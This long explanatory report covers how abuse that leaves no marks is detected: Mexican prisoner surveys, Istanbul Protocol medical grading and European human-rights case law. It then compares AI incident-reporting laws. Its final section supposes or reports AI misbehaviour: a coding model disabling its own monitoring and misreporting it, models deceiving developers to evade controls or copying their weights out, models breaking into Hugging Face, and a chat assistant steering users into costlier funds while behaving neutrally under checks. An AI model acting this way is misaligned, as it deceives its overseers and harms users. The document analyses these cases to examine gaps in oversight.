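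Carver and Handley left out ill-treatment that fell short of torture. Hans Draminsky Petersen, who praised their book, objected that the border between the two is blurred and that authorities can manipulate it, which would make torture look less common than it is. If a government relied on methods near that border, as Britain did in Northern Ireland in 1971, a torture score might miss the abuse.

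Petersen also doubted the value of pooling data of such uneven quality, since the average could hide a country where prevention worked exceptionally well. He objected that Carver and Handley had not analysed how preventive measures work together, because he thought each needs the others to be fully effective. They may disagree less on this last point than it appears from the regression, because Carver and Handley also credit monitors with improving detention practice.

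### What Mexican prisoners reported

Prisoners can report police abuse even if it left no mark. In late 2016, Mexico's national statistics agency individually interviewed a representative sample of 58,127 prisoners, about a quarter of the country's prison population, and promised them that judges and guards would not see their answers. *Institutionalized Police Brutality* (Magaloni and Rodriguez, 2020) used the survey to examine whether a reform of criminal procedure had reduced abuse.

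Mexican judges had long accepted confessions despite evidence that police had beaten the suspect. Under the reform, a confession counts only if the suspect's lawyer was present. Police must bring a suspect before the authorities immediately, and a judge then examines whether the arrest was legal. Judges can exclude any evidence that police obtained by violating fundamental rights, and all of these rules apply whether or not the suspect is injured.

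The interviewers asked about each type of abuse separately. The table shows how many prisoners said they suffered each type between their arrest and their arrival at the public prosecutor's office. The division between methods that usually leave marks and those that usually don't is approximate, and broadly follows Moore's.

| Abuse | Prisoners reporting it | Usually leaves marks? | Category in the study |
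|---|---|---|---|
| Kicks or punches | 58.6% | Yes | Brute force |
| Beatings with objects | 39.0% | Yes | Brute force |
| Crushing with a heavy object | 37.1% | Yes | Institutionalised torture |
| Suffocation or submersion | 36.6% | No | Institutionalised torture |
| Electric shocks | 19.9% | No | Institutionalised torture |
| Burns | 6.7% | Yes | Institutionalised torture |
| Stabbing | 4.0% | Yes | Institutionalised torture |
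| Threat of false charges | 51.8% | No | Threats |
| Threat to harm family | 28.9% | No | Threats |

More than a third of the prisoners reported suffocation or submersion, in a country where judges had often overlooked visible injuries. This suggests that police have reasons to use clean methods besides avoiding marks that judges might see. They may have been worried about journalists or human rights groups, or they may have used the methods they knew.

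### The effect of the reform

States introduced the new rules on 65 different dates between 2014 and June 2016, often one judicial district at a time, so police in some districts worked under the new rules while police elsewhere still worked under the old ones. Magaloni and Rodriguez used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in abuse in districts that had switched with the change over the same period in districts that had not. If abuse falls by 10 percentage points in a district that has switched and by 5 points in one that hasn't, the estimated effect of the reform is a 5-point reduction. The comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between districts and of national trends that affect them all equally.

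A simple before-and-after comparison would have been badly misleading. Among prisoners whom police arrested before the reform, 67.6% reported beatings and 56.3% reported at least one form of institutionalised torture. Afterwards the figures were 47.7% and 37.5%, a drop of almost 20 points in each case. But abuse had already been declining since about 2012. Once Magaloni and Rodriguez allowed for such trends, their main estimates of the reform's effect were much smaller:

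| | Before the reform | Fall due to the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 67.6% | 5.6 to 8.0 points |
| Institutionalised torture | 56.3% | 3.9 to 5.9 points |
| Threats | 65.0% | 5.5 to 7.1 points |

The largest estimated relative decline across the different models and police forces is 23% of the baseline. The main estimates are smaller, equivalent to declines of between 7% and 12% from the averages before the reform.

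Several checks support the view that the reform caused these declines. Magaloni and Rodriguez found no effect when they tested false start dates two, three or four years before the reform. Abuse also did not fall in the period after a state announced its timetable but before the rules changed. The fall was concentrated among the ministerial police, who investigate crimes for prosecutors. Institutionalised torture fell by almost 10 points among them but did not change measurably among municipal police. Investigators have the most use for confessions, so they should respond most when forced confessions lose their value.

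Congress had exempted organised crime from many of the new protections, and officials could hold suspects in these cases without charge for up to 40 days, then extend this by another 40. Magaloni and Rodriguez found almost no fall in torture among prisoners accused of these crimes. Their measure of this category is rough, since it includes all homicides and everyone in federal prison, but the reform seems to have worked mainly where its protections applied.

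Both scrutiny and policing were changing in Mexico. From 2006, the federal government sent soldiers and federal police to help local forces fight drug cartels. These operations raised torture by almost 10 points, more than the reform later reduced it, according to the main estimates.

### Did clean methods fall as well?

The category of institutionalised torture can't show whether scrutiny reduced torture or only hid it, because it mixes clean and scarring methods. Magaloni and Rodriguez placed a prisoner in it if he reported any one of five methods. A prisoner whom police crushed and suffocated counts the same as one they only suffocated, so the police could have stopped crushing prisoners, the method that scars, without changing the figure.

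An example with invented details shows why this matters. Suppose that before the reform, 56 prisoners in 100 were in the category, of whom 40 had suffered suffocation or shocks (clean methods) and 16 had suffered only crushing, burns or stabbing (scarring methods). After the reform, 51 are in the category. That 5-point fall could mean that the first group shrank from 40 to 35 while the second stayed at 16, or that the first grew to 45 while the second shrank to 6.

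Other parts of the results make a large switch to clean methods unlikely. If police had replaced beatings with suffocation, the mixed category should have grown, unless crushing, burning and stabbing fell enough to offset the increase. Instead, the category shrank. The decline in threats is stronger evidence, because threats leave no marks and are easy to make. If police had moved to coercion that leaves no trace, threats should have become more common, but they fell by about as much as beatings did.

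So clean torture probably fell in Mexico, although the published categories don't prove it. Because the interviewers recorded each method separately, researchers could check by running the same model on suffocation and electric shocks alone.

### The people a prison survey cannot reach

A survey of prisoners can record torture that left no injury and led to no official complaint, but it misses people whom police tortured and who did not end up in prison. The reform may have made this group larger, because judges began to release suspects after unlawful arrests.

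Suppose that police torture 56 of every 100 people they arrest, both before and after the reform. After the reform, judges start releasing one in five of the torture victims and nobody else. About 45 of the remaining 89 prisoners, or roughly 50%, are then torture victims. The survey would show a drop of more than 5 points, about the size of the estimated effect, even though police were torturing people at the same rate.

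Magaloni and Rodriguez checked whether a change in who was in prison could explain their results. Arrests for theft fell after the reform, for example, but this accounted for less than one percentage point of the decline in each type of abuse. Matching prisoners by crime, arresting force and sentencing status did not remove the effect either. These checks account for differences in the kind of case, but they can't show whether judges released torture victims while keeping other people accused of the same crime in prison.

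One known difference between the groups should have made abuse look worse after the reform. Of the prisoners arrested after the reform, 63% were still waiting for a sentence, compared with 30% of those arrested earlier. Prisoners without a sentence tend to report more abuse, perhaps because they hope doing so will help their case.

The best evidence that police really changed their behaviour comes from interviews with 115 officers in and around Mexico City, Monterrey and Guadalajara. A police chief told Magaloni and Rodriguez that his force had put cameras in the detention area and told officers to stop interrogating suspects there. Other officers complained that a judge could throw out a case because traffic had delayed the trip to the prosecutor's office. They resented the rules, which makes their accounts of following them more believable. But their complaints also confirm that judges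 were releasing suspects, so some of the measured decline in torture may still come from released victims missing from the survey.

Harm can also shift to people whom prison surveys never reach. Magaloni and Rodriguez cite a working paper by Kronick and Hausman, who found that similar reforms reduced arrests in Colombia and Venezuela but increased killings by police in Venezuela. Because suspects killed by police never become prisoners, this shift would make survey results look better while the harm got worse. It differs from the usual displacement toward less detectable harm, since a body is at least as easy to detect as a bruise.

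### Weighing displacement against reduction

The three studies conflict less than they first appear to. Conrad and colleagues have the most direct evidence of displacement, because they counted clean and scarring torture separately, but they did not show police changing methods as courts became stronger. The Mexican evidence follows a change in the rules, after which beatings and threats fell together, and that is hard to explain by displacement alone. Carver and Handley found a wider decline, which suggests torture really did fall, but they could not tell how much of it had become harder to see.

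A plausible explanation is that the effect of a penalty depends on what triggers it. Police can still benefit from torture by avoiding injuries if judges exclude confessions only when the suspect is injured, but they gain much less from torture by any method if judges exclude every confession made without a lawyer. This would account for the strong link between detention practice and lower torture, and for the decline in Mexico among the officers who most needed confessions. It remains a hypothesis because none of the three teams compared an injury-based rule with a procedural one in the same country.

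Police can also learn to manage the records used to check whether they followed procedure. Mexican officers told Magaloni and Rodriguez that they had learned not to write words such as "subdue" or "handcuff" in their reports, because judges might throw out the case. One police chief had stopped paying bonuses for arrests, which had given officers a reason to force confessions, and begun paying them for reducing crime figures and citizens' complaints. Officers could earn the new bonuses by treating people better, but also by discouraging them from complaining.

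## How can abuse that leaves no marks be proved?

A detainee who leaves a cell without injuries still remembers what happened there, and may have symptoms such as nightmares or panic. A doctor can check whether the detainee's account fits the symptoms and what other people have reported about the same police force. The main guide to this work is the United Nations' *Istanbul Protocol*, a manual on investigating and documenting torture. *Istanbul Protocol 2022 empowers health professionals to end torture* (Iacopino, Haar and colleagues, 2022) reports that no accepted international standard existed until a small group of health professionals, lawyers and human rights experts wrote one in the 1990s. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, published the current edition in 2022.

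### What an examiner compares

A full examination usually takes several hours, and the police should not be in the room. The clinician first asks the detainee to describe what happened in their own words, because naming a method in a question might introduce it into the account. The clinician asks about other methods only afterward. If the detainee answers no to some of these questions, the findings can be more credible, since someone exaggerating might be tempted to say yes to everything.

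OHCHR distinguishes internal from external consistency. Internal consistency means the parts of one case fit together. For example, a wound should have healed roughly as the person remembers, and the distress should have begun after the alleged abuse. External consistency means the account matches other sources, such as witnesses, treatment records and known torture practices in the region. Useful details include the position of the body, the material of a rope and the layout of the room.

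Known torture practices are a less reliable guide when torturers are changing their methods, because the first people to suffer a new method that leaves no marks will describe something no one has reported before. The United Nations advises caution in relying on them, since practices change over time and differ between places.

Some psychological symptoms are much better evidence than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of torture victims sleep badly after their release, compared with 40% of people the same police held but didn't torture. An examiner who was 50% confident that someone had been tortured would become only 60% confident after learning that the person sleeps badly. Now suppose that 30% of people whom police suffocated have nightmares about a bag over the head, compared with 3% of other former detainees. A report of such nightmares would raise the examiner's confidence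 that police suffocated the person from 50% to 91%. OHCHR likewise says that nightmares and flashbacks about the alleged abuse are more likely to come from that abuse than from some other trauma. But a clinician usually has no evidence of a nightmare except the patient's report.

### The scale of consistency

The clinician then grades how well each finding fits the allegation, on a scale with five levels:

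| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not consistent with | The alleged abuse could not have caused the finding |
| Consistent with | The abuse could have caused it, but so could many other things |
| Highly consistent with | The abuse could have caused it, and there are few other possible causes |
| Typical of | This kind of abuse usually produces the finding, but other causes are possible |
| Diagnostic of | Nothing else could have caused it |

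People react so differently to the same treatment that clinicians don't commonly use the grade "typical of" for psychological evidence. They rarely use "diagnostic of" either, so a detainee with no physical findings will seldom get beyond the middle grade for any single symptom.

The clinician must also grade the case as a whole on the same scale. The overall grade is normally the highest that any one finding received, but it can be higher if many findings support the same conclusion. This helps people without marks, though the clinician has to be careful about counting symptoms separately. Insomnia, anxiety and poor concentration often occur together, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated findings.

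These grades are not probabilities or verdicts. The United Nations tells clinicians to avoid legal phrases such as "more likely than not" and to let the court decide whether the person is telling the truth.

### When the examination finds nothing

According to the United Nations, torture may have taken place even when there is no physical or psychological evidence of it, since acts of torture "frequently leave no permanent marks". It encourages clinicians to record what might explain the lack of evidence, because the explanation may support the claim of torture.

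The rule is soundest for clean methods. How much the absence of marks should count against a claim depends on the alleged method and the time that has passed. Suppose that a beating leaves marks the next day in 80% of cases and suffocation in 5%, and that people who weren't tortured have none. An examiner who first thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and finds no marks the next day should lower that estimate to 17% for a beating but only to 49% for suffocation. If the examination takes place a month later, when only 10% of beatings still show, the estimate for a beating should fall only to 47%. A late examination that finds no marks is therefore very weak evidence against either claim.

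Some states have nevertheless cleared the accused because examinations found no signs of abuse. Iacopino and colleagues, who all helped to develop the manual's new edition, write that perpetrators have escaped blame when examinations found no physical or psychological signs, and they cite a 2008 report on Mexico. They add that official bans have prevented independent clinicians from testifying. The United Nations reports that some accused parties successfully defended themselves by arguing that the alleged victim did not meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Officials in some countries have also prosecuted people for making "false allegations" against the police. The United Nations warns that misusing the manual in this way may amount to complicity in torture.

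An official examination that finds no injuries can leave a victim worse off than no examination, because a court may treat the report as evidence that no abuse occurred, when it would have treated a missing report as a gap in the evidence.

### Who has to explain an injury

Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Tomasi* rule, the burden of proof moves to the state when a detainee who entered custody in good health comes out injured. The court applied the rule again in *Ribitsch v. Austria* (1995) and *Selmouni v. France* (1999). It also said in both cases that a state remains responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights even if its own courts acquit the officers.

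The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) says that once the burden of proof has shifted to the government, the government has to produce evidence that casts doubt on the detainee's account. If it offers no satisfactory explanation, the court can draw unfavourable conclusions.

All of this still depends on an injury. In a partial dissent in *Veznedaroğlu v. Turkey* at the European Court of Human Rights, Judge Giovanni Bonello wrote that the burden of proof shifts "in the presence of injuries which were not there at the time of arrest".

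### One detainee, with and without a bruise

Xabier Beortegui's case shows how much an abuse claim can depend on a bruise. Spain's Civil Guard arrested him in Pamplona in January 2011 on suspicion of belonging to an organisation linked to the Basque armed group ETA. A doctor who examined him that morning found only bruising on his wrists, and Beortegui said nobody had mistreated him. He alleged that after the examination, officers hit him on the head, ribs and testicles during the drive to Madrid, and later suffocated him with a plastic bag. He spent three days without outside contact or a lawyer of his choice.

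A forensic doctor in Madrid saw Beortegui seven times in four days. Beortegui mostly refused to let the doctor examine him, and on the third day he said he had suffered no ill-treatment. On the fourth day he described the bag and the blows and showed his ribs and lower back, where the doctor saw no signs of violence. The doctor attributed the marks on his wrists to handcuffs. A psychologist who saw him less than a month after his release found symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and his family doctor found mild anxiety.

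The Spanish courts closed Beortegui Martínez's complaint of ill-treatment without questioning the officers. In *Beortegui Martínez c. España* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged how hard it is to prove abuse that leaves no marks. It ruled that Spain had failed to investigate properly and awarded him €20,000 for moral damage. But largely because of that failure, the court could not find beyond reasonable doubt that the ill-treatment had happened.

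If the doctor in Madrid had found and photographed a fresh bruise on Beortegui's ribs, the examination in Pamplona would have shown that the bruise was new. Beortegui's own statement that the arrest had been peaceful would have ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation. The table compares this hypothetical case with the real one. The grades are estimates because neither case includes a full Istanbul Protocol examination.

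| | With a fresh bruise | Without a bruise |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | New injury in custody | Only handcuff marks |
| Likely medical grade | "Consistent with", perhaps "highly consistent with" | "Consistent with", perhaps "highly consistent with" |
| Who has to produce evidence | Spain | Beortegui |
| Ruling | Probably ill-treatment and failure to investigate | Failure to investigate only |

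A bruise on the ribs has many possible causes, so on the medical scale it might rank no higher than the psychological symptoms. In court, however, it would have shifted the burden of proof. Even a small bruise could have been enough, because the court treats any force against a detainee as a violation in principle unless the detainee's conduct made it strictly necessary. The marks on his wrists did not help him because the doctor had a plausible explanation for them.

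A real case with documented injuries ended much as the table suggests. Civil Guard officers arrested Igor Portu and Mattin Sarasola in 2008, and one of the two detainees needed intensive care. Spain's Supreme Court overturned the convictions of four officers and attributed the worst injuries to unspecified later events. According to Liberties' *Spain Gets 1st Conviction for Inhuman or Degrading Treatment*, the European court found that neither the Spanish courts nor the government had offered a convincing explanation. It held Spain responsible for the ill-treatment, whereas in ten earlier cases it had found only a failure to investigate. The comparison with Beortegui is imperfect because these injuries were far worse than a bruise and Spain had investigated them.

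### Rulings without a physical injury

At least once, the court has shifted the burden of proof to the state when a detainee could show no physical injury. Azerbaijani forces captured Artur Badalyan, an Armenian, near the border in 2009 and held him for 22 months. He said that they beat his legs and gave him electric shocks through his fingers. The day after his release, he entered hospital in Armenia suffering from fear, anxiety and depression. Three months later, doctors diagnosed a chronic delusional disorder.

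In *Badalyan v. Azerbaijan* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights noted that Badalyan's account was detailed and consistent and that he had supplied the only evidence available to him. The court decided that this, together with his symptoms, was enough to require an explanation from Azerbaijan. The government replied that 22 months of constant torture would have damaged his health much more. It also produced a two-sentence doctor's note, dated ten days before his release, which recorded no signs of mental illness.

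The court was not satisfied. It noted that Azerbaijan had given no information about where it had held Badalyan, his conditions or his daily routine. His family had not known where he was for almost 18 months, and the court said it could draw inferences from this too. It found a violation by six votes to one and classed the treatment as degrading.

The ruling extends the old presumption to mental injuries, but still requires an injury. The case began with a diagnosis and the missing information strengthened it, so the judgment doesn't show that missing records would be enough by themselves. Mental illness is also harder to date than a bruise, and Badalyan had no medical documents for the ten years before his capture. Two judges who agreed with the ruling added a note on his later diagnosis of schizophrenia, because researchers do not fully understand its causes.

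Beortegui also had psychological symptoms and had been held for a time without outside contact, but the court did not shift the burden of proof in his case. His symptoms were milder, his detention was much shorter, and Spain could produce a forensic doctor's reports from every day of it. Those reports contained little to support his claim, partly because he had refused most of the examinations.

In *Labita v. Italy*, eight judges dissented when the majority found insufficient proof that guards on the prison island of Pianosa had mistreated an inmate (Pastor Ridruejo, Bonello and colleagues, 2000). The inmate complained of threats, insults and being made to run along a slippery corridor, and the dissenters noted that such treatment would not necessarily leave detectable scars. They warned that states "will have an interest in not investigating" if a lack of evidence protects them from the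 more serious finding that abuse took place. A proper inquiry might prove the abuse, while a poor one leads at worst to a ruling that the inquiry was inadequate.

This is displacement by a government, which can avoid creating evidence just as an interrogator can avoid leaving marks. The dissenters proposed lowering the standard of proof whenever a state fails to investigate effectively. That would remove the advantage of not investigating, but the standard in the court's guide is still proof beyond reasonable doubt.

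### The cost of accepting weaker evidence

If courts accept accounts and symptoms in place of injuries, they will uphold more false accusations. The number depends on how common false claims are. Suppose that 200 people without injuries complain of torture, and that a careful examination supports 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If 150 of the claims are true, it supports 90 true claims and 5 false ones. If only 20 are true, it supports 12 true claims and 18 false ones. A court that required an injury would uphold none of the false claims, but it would also reject every true one.

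OHCHR accepts that some people invent claims of torture and that others exaggerate a minor experience. It argues that inventing a convincing case takes detailed knowledge of trauma symptoms, which few people have. This argument is reasonable for unprepared claimants but weaker for coached ones, since anyone can read OHCHR's manual. Inconsistencies are a poor test of honesty, because trauma can damage memory and real victims often contradict themselves. A clinician who suspects fabrication should therefore interview the person again, speak to family or friends if possible, and ask a colleague for a second opinion if doubts remain.

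Courts can also limit the damage from a mistaken finding by separating the state's responsibility from an officer's guilt. The European court can order a government to pay compensation, but as it noted in *Selmouni*, only the national courts can decide whether the officers committed a crime. Pastor Ridruejo and colleagues used this difference to argue that the court does not have to apply the standard of proof used in criminal trials. A mistaken finding would still be unfair to the officers, because their colleagues and neighbours may not care about the distinction.

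Spain took the risk of false claims seriously in Beortegui's case. Its government called his application an abuse of rights for the benefit of a criminal organisation and said it could endanger police, lawyers and doctors. The European Court of Human Rights still agreed to hear the case, and said that questioning the officers could have clarified the facts "one way or the other".

Video recordings could have done the same, but the Civil Guard said that its premises had no recording equipment and that the judge had not ordered any recordings. A Council of Europe committee that inspected Spanish detention centres in 2011 found that three of the six investigating judges at the national court routinely ordered constant video recording of detainees held without outside contact. But in the first five months of that year, every such detention went through a judge who did not. Recordings might also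 have cleared the officers if Beortegui's accusation was false.

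## Which AI reporting rules wait for visible harm?

Most legal duties to report AI incidents begin only after harm occurs, much as the European Court of Human Rights shifts the burden of proof only after an injury. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced models both list harms such as death and injury, and a company that finds none of them usually doesn't have to report anything. The main exceptions are for cybersecurity breaches and models that deceive their developers. Some public databases accept reports of near misses, but nobody has to submit them.

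### The triggers compared

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that recent laws define narrow categories of harm and leave the general term "incident" undefined. Voluntary definitions are broader. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers both alleged harm and "near harm".

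| Rule or definition | What must have happened | Must harm have occurred? | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority, or in some cases to the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
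| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, except for a breach | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition) | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Yes for three kinds, no for deception of the developer | In California, developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | In California, 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
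| OECD, AI incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Yes | No duty | None |
| OECD, AI hazard | An event that could lead to such harm | No | No duty | None |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | No | Anyone to the database | None |

The public can read the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which collects cases from news reports. Reports under the laws go to an authority instead, and neither Article 73 nor the incident-reporting part of the European code requires anyone to publish them.

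### Harm under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, or AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The reporting deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

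The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system, but some of its tests are hard to meet. Property damage should generally count only if it leaves the property unfit for its intended use, and in any case only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The Act does not say that a breach of fundamental-rights law has to be serious, but the draft would count only breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale.

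Even this narrow reading includes some harm that leaves no visible damage. One of the Commission's examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The case of the biased lender that Mengesha and colleagues describe is similar and would probably meet the definition. But a provider has to report only what it knows about, and in their example nobody ever identified the pattern.

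One definition in the Act does cover future harm, since a "widespread infringement" includes conduct that is "likely to harm" people in several countries. But the European Commission interprets the Act to mean that such an infringement must also be a serious incident. The phrase therefore shortens the reporting deadline to two days in some cases without creating a duty to report before harm occurs.

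Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment does not name Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone those that define which systems are high-risk, and without them it is unclear whom the reporting duty would bind. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, also gives the later dates for incident reporting. Most high-risk systems already on the market before those rules apply will stay outside them unless their design changes significantly.

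Article 55, in the European Union's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, already applies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

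Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Both count even if no one is injured. A company includes data on near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident that it is already reporting, so near misses alone would produce no report.

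An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Companies may also report more than the Act requires, as OpenAI may have done in a filing that Hennis (2026) describes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

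### California's four kinds of incident

California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. As Sidhu and colleagues quote the law, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
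2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

California's lawmakers used amendments to narrow some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by a State Assembly committee.

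The effect is easiest to see with stolen weights. Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. Under the European code, it has five days to tell the AI Office. In California, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. By then the thief is running the model on other computers, where the developer can't see what it does. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general problem with waiting for confirmed harm, since a developer may observe the dangerous event but not its consequences.

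The threshold for catastrophe is also very high. According to Gomez and colleagues, more than 50 people must die or be seriously injured, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. Their example, a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, could fall well short of both figures.

The fourth category does not require an injury, but the developer must have noticed the deception. Suppose an engineer reads the logs of a coding model and finds that it switched off its own monitoring and then reported that the monitoring was running. The developer would then have to decide whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a company that would prefer not to report has some room to conclude that the increase was not material.

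The number of reports could therefore be a poor guide to how much deception there is. For example, two models might each deceive their developer 20 times a year in ways that meet the law's test. If the developer catches half of the first model's deceptions and one in 20 of the second's, it will report the first model ten times and the second once, so the model that is better at deceiving will look safer.

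The exception for tests has a similar drawback. An engineer who builds a test to tempt a model into switching off its monitoring may be more likely to find deception than one who reads ordinary logs, but only deception found in the logs could require a report. Still, there is a good reason for the exception, because developers would have an incentive to test less if every successful test led to a report.

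New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same strengths and gaps as California's law. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### An assistant that steers its users

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant that runs on its own general-purpose model and answers questions about savings. For six months, the assistant slightly favours funds that charge 0.3 percentage points more in annual fees than equally good alternatives. As a result, 400,000 people each put €5,000 into a more expensive fund. Each loses €7.50 over the six months, and together they lose €3 million. Nobody complains, because a single conversation looks like ordinary advice.

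The table shows what would happen under each rule if nobody noticed the steering, and what would happen if the company found it during a review. It assumes that Article 73 already applies to high-risk systems.

| Rule or definition | Nobody notices | The company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report | Probably no duty, because the assistant is not high-risk and each loss is small |
| Article 55 and the code | No report | Probably no duty, unless the steering broke fundamental-rights law |
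| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No report | No duty, because the assistant misled its users rather than its developer |
| OECD | Meets the definition of an incident, but goes unrecorded | An incident, but with no duty to report |
| AI Incident Database | No entry | Eligible if somebody submits it |

Article 73 would probably not apply even if the company knew everything. The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not general savings advice. Even if the assistant did count as high-risk, each user lost only 0.15% of the money invested, far below the 5% in the draft guidance on property. The answer might be different if the assistant had steered only members of an ethnic minority towards the expensive funds. That could be a large-scale breach of their rights, even if each person had lost the same €7.50.

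The code of practice comes closer to covering this case. As Gomez and colleagues note, it names large-scale manipulation as one of four high-risk areas, so a provider has to consider the danger in advance. But the reporting deadlines apply to a list of specific harms, and manipulation is not on it. The company would have to report the steering only if it had led to one of those harms. The AI Office would not receive data on near misses either, because there would be no serious incident to attach them to.

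Under California's rules, the loss is far too small to be a catastrophe, since more than 130 million people would have to lose €7.50 each before the total reached €1 billion. The fourth category could apply if the assistant had given neutral advice whenever it detected one of the developer's checks, because it would then have deceived the developer as well. The company would still have to notice the deception and conclude that it materially increased catastrophic risk. It might reason that a model able to pass checks this way could also hide something much worse.

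The OECD definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote sets no minimum for harm to property, so the €7.50 losses qualify as an AI incident. Before the first user followed the advice, the steering was an AI hazard. The AI Incident Database would accept a report of it at either stage. But these broad definitions make little difference while nobody knows about the steering, and news reports and public submissions are unlikely to reveal it.

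The legal rules fail in this example even though the harm has already happened. The users have lost money, but the law does not cover losses of this kind and nobody has noticed them. Adding near misses to the reporting rules would not solve either problem.

### The case for waiting for harm

Requiring reports only after harm keeps their number down. The European Commission says that limiting the reporting duty to serious incidents has an "important filtering function", since authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action. AI systems make many mistakes that could in theory hurt someone. A popular medical chatbot might produce thousands of near misses, such as a wrong dose that the user's doctor corrects.

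Suppose an authority can investigate 300 cases a year. Under a harm-based rule, it receives 100 reports and investigates them all. A broader rule adds 5,000 reports of near misses, 200 of which point to a serious flaw. If the authority picked cases at random from all 5,100, it would investigate only about 6 of the 100 harmful incidents and 12 of those 200 near misses.

An authority could instead investigate the 100 harmful incidents first and use its remaining capacity for near misses. Even if it chose the near misses at random, it would find about 8 of the 200 serious flaws without investigating any fewer harmful incidents. It would find more if it could recognise which near misses were important. The stronger objection to broad reporting is therefore the burden on companies, which would have to identify and write up 5,000 additional cases.

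Another advantage of waiting for harm is legal certainty. A company can usually establish whether somebody died, but it has to judge whether somebody could have died, and a wrong answer can lead to a fine. A rule that waits for harm is also easier to enforce, because a court can check whether the harm occurred.

In practice, harm-based rules are often less clear than this. Gomez and colleagues point out that before applying the EU's test for rights infringements, a developer must work out which laws are relevant, what would breach each one and what a breach would look like in its own data. The Act also sets no measurable threshold for serious harm to health. The draft guidance gives examples, such as a hospital stay, but a developer rarely knows whether a user has gone to hospital.

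Numerical thresholds can make it clearer when a company must report. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, sets several, including more than 100,000 affected clients and a financial impact above €100,000. If an AI law borrowed those two figures, the savings assistant would exceed both, with 400,000 affected users and €3 million in losses. The company would then clearly have to report the steering once it knew about it, even though no single user had suffered serious harm.

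### The case for reporting earlier

Near misses can reveal a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone, and there are usually more of them than accidents. Suppose a fault causes an accident once in 50 times it occurs. An authority that hears only about accidents will learn of the fault, on average, on its 50th occurrence. One that also hears about near misses could investigate after the second or third.

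Aviation is the usual model for investigating near misses. Gomez and colleagues note that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, requires near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. The purpose is to prevent them from happening again rather than to punish the crew. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

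The no-blame principle matters because a monitored party has little reason to report a near miss that nobody else saw. If a regulator used such reports to impose fines, companies could reduce their fines by making their systems safer, but also by searching less carefully for near misses, which would be displacement. A no-blame rule weakens the incentive to search less carefully but can't remove it, because a company may still fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

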